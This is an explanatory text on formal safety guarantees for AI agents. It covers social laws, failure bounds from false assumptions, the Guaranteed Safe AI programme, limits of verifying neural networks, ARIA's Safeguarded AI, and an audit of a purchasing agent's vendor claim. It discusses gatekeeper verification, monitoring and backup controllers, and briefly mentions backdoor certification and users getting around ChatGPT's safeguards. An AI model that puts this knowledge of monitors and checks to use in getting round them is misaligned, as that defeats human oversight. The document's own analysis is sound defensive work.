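A social law restricts what every agent in an environment may do, as traffic rules do for drivers. *Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments* (Fernandez, Probine and colleagues, 2026) studies how much reward such a law can guarantee when actions have partly random results.

Each agent plans as if all the others followed a simple default policy, such as doing nothing. Let E_i be the expected reward of agent i's best policy under this assumption. An environment is α-robust if every agent i still gets at least αE_i when all the agents follow the policies they chose this way. This makes planning much easier. An agent with four actions considers only those four at each step, while planning jointly for ten such agents would mean considering about a million combinations.

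In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, suppose each player expects the other to be honest by default. Each then plans to cheat and expects a reward of 5, but because both cheat, each earns 1, so α is 0.2. A law that forbids cheating lowers the expected reward to 3 but raises α to 1. The reward each player can count on, αE_i, therefore rises from 1 to 3.

To calculate α, Fernandez and colleagues first find all the actions that are optimal in each agent's own plan. For each agent, they then find the combination of these actions that gives that agent the lowest expected reward, F_i. The largest α that holds for every agent is the smallest of the ratios F_i/E_i.

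The simplest example has two agents at opposite corners of a two-by-two grid, each trying to reach the other's corner without colliding. With no law, neither can guarantee itself anything, because the other might run into it. If both may move only clockwise, both arrive safely. In experiments on longer grids, the clockwise rule gave an α of 1 when moves never went wrong, but no law gave perfect robustness when an agent could slip into a neighbouring cell. Requiring all agents to move slowly prevented slips, but in some cases the delay did more harm than the slips would have.

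The guarantee requires all agents to obey the law and follow a policy that is optimal in their own simplified plan, in every state, including unlikely ones. The designer must know the environment's probabilities and every agent's rewards. Fernandez and colleagues assume that the agents are neither adversarial nor cooperative. They mention earlier work by Michael Wooldridge and others on rules that still work when a limited number of agents disobey.

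A single agent that doesn't know the law can break the guarantee. On the two-by-two grid, if one agent moves clockwise and the other anticlockwise, they collide on their first move and neither earns anything. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player even gains by breaking the law, earning 5 while the law-abiding player gets 0. An open environment has no authority that can prevent this, so the purchasing agent can rely on such a law only where a marketplace or another operator blocks forbidden actions or makes them unprofitable.

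## Judging whether a theorem covers a deployed agent

A theorem about a purchasing agent describes a mathematical model of the agent and its market. To apply it to a real agent, a company also needs evidence that the model's assumptions are true. Let δ be the theorem's own failure probability and η the probability that at least one assumption is false. Then

$$\Pr[\text{failure}]\le\delta+\eta.$$

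A failure happens either while every assumption holds, which has probability at most δ, or while some assumption is false, which has probability at most η, so the probability of failure is at most δ + η. If δ is one in a million and η is 5%, this bound is 5.0001%. A better theorem with a δ of one in a billion would barely lower it, while halving η would nearly halve it.

A false assumption doesn't always cause a failure. If only one in ten did, the true risk in this example would be about 0.5%. But a company can't count on a rate that low when sellers profit from finding the false assumption.

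The proof supplies δ, but η is a judgement about the world and is much harder to justify. To support an η of 5% with 95% confidence from past cases alone, the company would need 59 comparable deployments in which every assumption held. Some assumptions seem too obvious to check. For example, in 2026, developers wrongly assumed that several tests of AI agents were isolated from outside systems.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

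*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes a research programme for producing guarantees about advanced AI systems. The approach has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it fails to. The AI system can remain a black box, because the verifier can check each output before it takes effect.

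Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't provide this kind of assurance, partly because an adversary may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. The paper compares AI with bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but a deeper theory of engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of safety-critical AI to carry a similar burden of proof. They add that regulators and the public can challenge a written specification, and that rival parties can check a proof without trusting each other.

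The programme grades each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Component | Lowest levels | Middle levels | Highest levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | No explicit model, or a trained black-box simulator | Causal models that humans test or fully audit | Models proved consistent with physics, or a proof that covers every possible world |
| Specification (0–7) | None, human judges, or plain-language rules that a black-box AI interprets | Handwritten rules for limited properties, or formulas with learned or AI-written parts | Handwritten rules for comprehensive safety, or a full encoding of what humans want |
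| Verifier (0–10) | No guarantee, or increasingly thorough tests | Methods that would cover every input if they ran for ever | Known coverage after a finite time, a sound bound on the probability of failure, or a proof that humans can read |

According to Dalrymple and colleagues, strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. A high grade for one component doesn't imply a high grade for the others. For example, anyone can read the proof of the purchasing agent's spending cap, and the proof holds for every possible seller, but the specification covers only one limited property.

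If the world model may be wrong, the guarantee weakens as the number of steps grows. Suppose a proof covers n steps, and at each step the model goes wrong with probability at most ε, given that it has been right so far. The system then meets the specification with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If each order is one step and ε is 0.1%, this lower bound is about 95% for 50 orders but only 37% for 1,000. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a limited time and verifying it again before it continues. This helps only if each new verification uses new evidence about the model. Otherwise, the bound for 20 periods of 50 orders each is still 37%.

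They also recommend monitoring the deployed system for signs that the world model is inaccurate and keeping a trustworthy backup system ready to take over. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car validated for certain levels of visibility. The car has to detect when visibility drops below those levels and work out what this means for safe driving.

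Monitoring lowers the second term of the inequality. If η is 5%, and a monitor detects 80% of false assumptions early enough for a safe backup to take over, the term falls to 1%. The purchasing agent's backup is easy because it can just stop buying, whereas a moving car can't simply switch off its controller. But if a seller plans to cheat on a later order, a monitor can't detect the plan before that order.

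### Objections and replies

Critics of the programme argue that the physical world is too complex to model well enough for a proof. In 2022, a leading simulation covered a single minimal cell for 20 minutes of simulated time, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even with a perfect model of the body, researchers would need detailed measurements of its initial state.

Supporters reply that a model can be reliable without being exact if it is a sound over-approximation, meaning that it allows for everything the real system might do. For example, a model can set an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature without predicting its value. Credal sets and the abstractions used to build shields work the same way, and all of these make the agent give up some useful actions. For an unknown seller, the only clearly sound model may be that the seller can do anything, which guarantees the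 agent little more than its maxmin value.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI capable of carrying out complicated dangerous plans would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. But humans might not be able to audit the AI's model. Supporters accept that the approach suits well-understood systems such as electricity grids better than chatbots or problems that depend on what individual people do. Dealing with unknown sellers is much closer to the second group.

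Critics also object that existing proofs cover only part of what safety requires. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain internal errors in the landing software of NASA's Perseverance rover, but they didn't prove that the rover would land safely. The critics cite an analysis that attributes about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave the other 80%. They expect guarantees about AI in the physical world to cover, at best, rough approximations over short periods.

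Supporters answer that they aren't promising certainty, and that a guarantee over a short period can be enough. If a simple backup controller can return a system to safety from a known set of states, the proof only has to show that the main controller will keep the system within that set for the next two steps. The backup can then take over before the system leaves the set. This works well for a machine with known dynamics, but when an agent makes purchases, the backup can't recover money that a seller has already taken.

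Critics also ask how anyone would know that a deployed machine is the one described in the proof. Supporters suggest cryptographic signatures and tamper-resistant hardware. They have not yet solved the problem, as Nora Ammann acknowledges in *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the current plan of a British research programme based on these ideas.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that the three-part framework only shifts the problem to showing that the world model matches the world. He would rather list what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't be a problem. He gives the example of a proposal that DNA synthesis machines should have to prove that their products are safe for humans, which he considers far beyond present biology. A supporter of the proposal replies that a machine would only have to refuse any sequence missing from an approved list. This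 is much easier to prove, but the guarantee then depends on the experts who compile the list, which partly confirms the objection.

Supporters' general reply is that every safety argument relies on assumptions about the world, and an explicit model lets other people inspect them. Both sides seem to have a point, given the inequality. A proof reduces δ but not η, as Hatfield-Dodds says, while writing the assumptions down makes it easier to estimate η and decide what to monitor. Critics have also argued that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless, but this is true only if η is zero. Supporters don't claim that it is, although the name "guaranteed safe" might suggest it.

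### The largest networks verified so far

Present tools are far from being able to prove that the agent's language model never makes a bad purchase, though such a proof might let a company avoid much of this. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, a 2025 survey, reports that verifiers can certify small networks against hidden malicious behaviour when inputs change only slightly. Beyond roughly ten million parameters, they run out of time or give bounds too loose to be useful. The survey describes all current large language models as effectively unverifiable.

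The limit is much lower if the proof has to cover the software as it runs. Many verifiers treat a network's numbers as exact, but computers round them at every step. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested tools that account for this rounding and found that networks of 64 to 512 neurons were at the upper limit of what they could handle. Researchers are working on better tools. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which eight teams ran their verifiers on 25 sets of benchmarks.

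Researchers can sometimes go further by proving a very narrow property. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) reports a proof about closing quotation marks at the scale of GPT-2, an early large language model. The proof covers a circuit that the researchers constructed, not the mechanism the original model learned. It applies only to a specified set of inputs, and the researchers found a counterexample outside that set.

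Trying every input isn't a feasible alternative, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the units of text a model reads), there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token inputs. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that sees only inputs and outputs may have to try them all in the worst case. Supporters of guaranteed safe AI largely accept these limits, so they propose to verify outputs instead of large models. For the purchasing agent, this means proving a property of the payment check.

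### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

David Dalrymple was the first director of Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The programme began in mid-2024 and is due to end in 2027. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in critical industries while a "gatekeeper" checked its outputs against a formal model. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind such gatekeepers.

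The programme has since changed direction. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that ARIA dropped plans for a team to develop specialised AI for this work because general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary skills. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for the team into tools for modelling and verification. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, wrote in May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

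ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme now concentrates on open-source tools and cybersecurity. According to its web page, eight projects are sharing £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. ARIA cancelled a planned second funding round for AI that manages physical systems, although existing projects will finish. The main results will therefore probably concern software, where the world model is easiest to get right, and may not settle the dispute about the physical world.

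Early signs suggest that AI can make such proofs easier to produce. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* describes a four-week project in which AI agents helped prove security properties of the Signal messaging app's protocol. The proofs cover parts of the protocol, not the whole app. Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions, which humans still have to check.

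### Auditing a claim about the purchasing agent

Suppose a vendor claims that its purchasing agent "loses at most 1 per cent to any seller" and cites the regret bound for multiplicative weights. A company considering the agent places 500 orders a year at an average of €100, or €50,000 in total. For each order, the agent chooses between nine sellers and buying nothing. No order costs more than €500, and none is worth over €500 more than its price. The table lists the evidence the company should look for.

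| Part of the claim | Evidence that supports it | Evidence that it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Property | A formula that defines loss in euros and names the benchmark | A history that satisfies the formula even though a seller cheated the company |
| Horizon | A bound calculated for the company's own number of orders | A bound that takes longer to reach 1% than the agent will be in use |
| Environment class | Contracts and product lists showing that no order can lose more than its price | An exclusive contract, or a part whose failure stops production |
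| Counterparty model | A proof that allows for how sellers react to the agent | A seller whose prices start low and rise once the agent relies on it |
| Observation | Inspection and arrival records that sellers cannot change | A parcel that the records show as delivered but the warehouse never received |
| Identity | A checked company registration or a large deposit for each account | Two seller accounts that share a bank account |
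| Implementation | A proof about the deployed code, and bank statements that match the payment check's log | A payment that appears on the statement but not in the log |

**Property.** The vendor's 1% is a regret of 0.01 per order on a scale from 0 to 1. Here that scale runs from a loss of €500 to a gain of €500, so 0.01 is €10, or 10% of an average order. The benchmark is the best single option, and one of the options is to buy nothing. So the theorem implies that, over enough orders, the agent's expected result is at most €10 per order worse than buying nothing. It doesn't limit the share of the agent's payment that each seller can take, so a seller could still accept €100 and deliver nothing.

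**Horizon.** With ten options, the bound falls to 0.01 only after about 11,500 orders, which would take the company 23 years. After the first year's 500 orders, the bound is 0.048, so the vendor could claim a limit of €48 per order for that year, but not €10.

**Environment class.** The bound requires every result to lie within the stated range, so it covers only goods whose failure costs no more than their price. If a faulty part could stop production and cost the company €20,000, the range would be €20,500 wide, and the first-year limit would rise to about €984 per order. The bound also doesn't include lasting harm, such as the future cost of a permanent ban from a marketplace.

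**Counterparty model.** As the vendor says, the bound holds even for sellers that react to earlier orders, but it doesn't prevent the earlier scheme of free goods followed by high prices. Trials with sellers trained to exploit the agent might reveal such a weakness, but they can't rule it out. The bound still supports the comparison with buying nothing, but not any claim that the agent gets good prices.

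Because the agent sees only what its chosen seller ships, the company has to use the weaker bound for Exp3, which is about 0.57, or €568, per order after 500 orders. The agent could not lose that much on any order, so the theorem gives the company no useful limit in the first year. The bound would take over 3,000 years to fall to 0.01.

The earlier rule still limits the agent to €500 outstanding with a seller for undelivered goods, which happens to be 1% of the company's annual spending. A version of the vendor's claim therefore holds, but because of the payment check, not the learning algorithm. A seller that can mark its own parcels as delivered can clear its balance and take another €500, so the arrival records should come from the company's warehouse.

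**Identity.** A fraudster with ten accounts could take €5,000, or 10% of a year's spending, so the claim should refer to "any account" instead of "any seller". The company could avoid this by applying the €500 limit to all sellers together, but then the agent could have only five average orders in transit at once, and a single €500 theft would stop all purchases until a manager intervened.

**Implementation.** The proof of the €500 rule assumes that the system checks one payment at a time. Suppose the agent submits two €300 orders to the same seller at once. If the software reads the balance for both before recording either, it approves both, and the balance reaches €600. A proof about the deployed code could rule this out, and a payment check is small enough to make one realistic. Comparing bank statements with the log would reveal payments that bypassed the check, but only after they had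 been made.

The proof has a failure probability of zero, so the remaining risk comes from its assumptions. Suppose the company estimates that, over a year, there is a 1% chance of a false arrival record, a 0.5% chance that a payment bypasses the check and a 0.5% chance of an error in the deployed code. The chance that at least one of these happens is at most 2%, so the company can claim, with a probability of at least 98%, that during the year no seller account will hold more than €500 of the company's money for goods that haven't arrived. The claim doesn't cover inferior goods or high prices.
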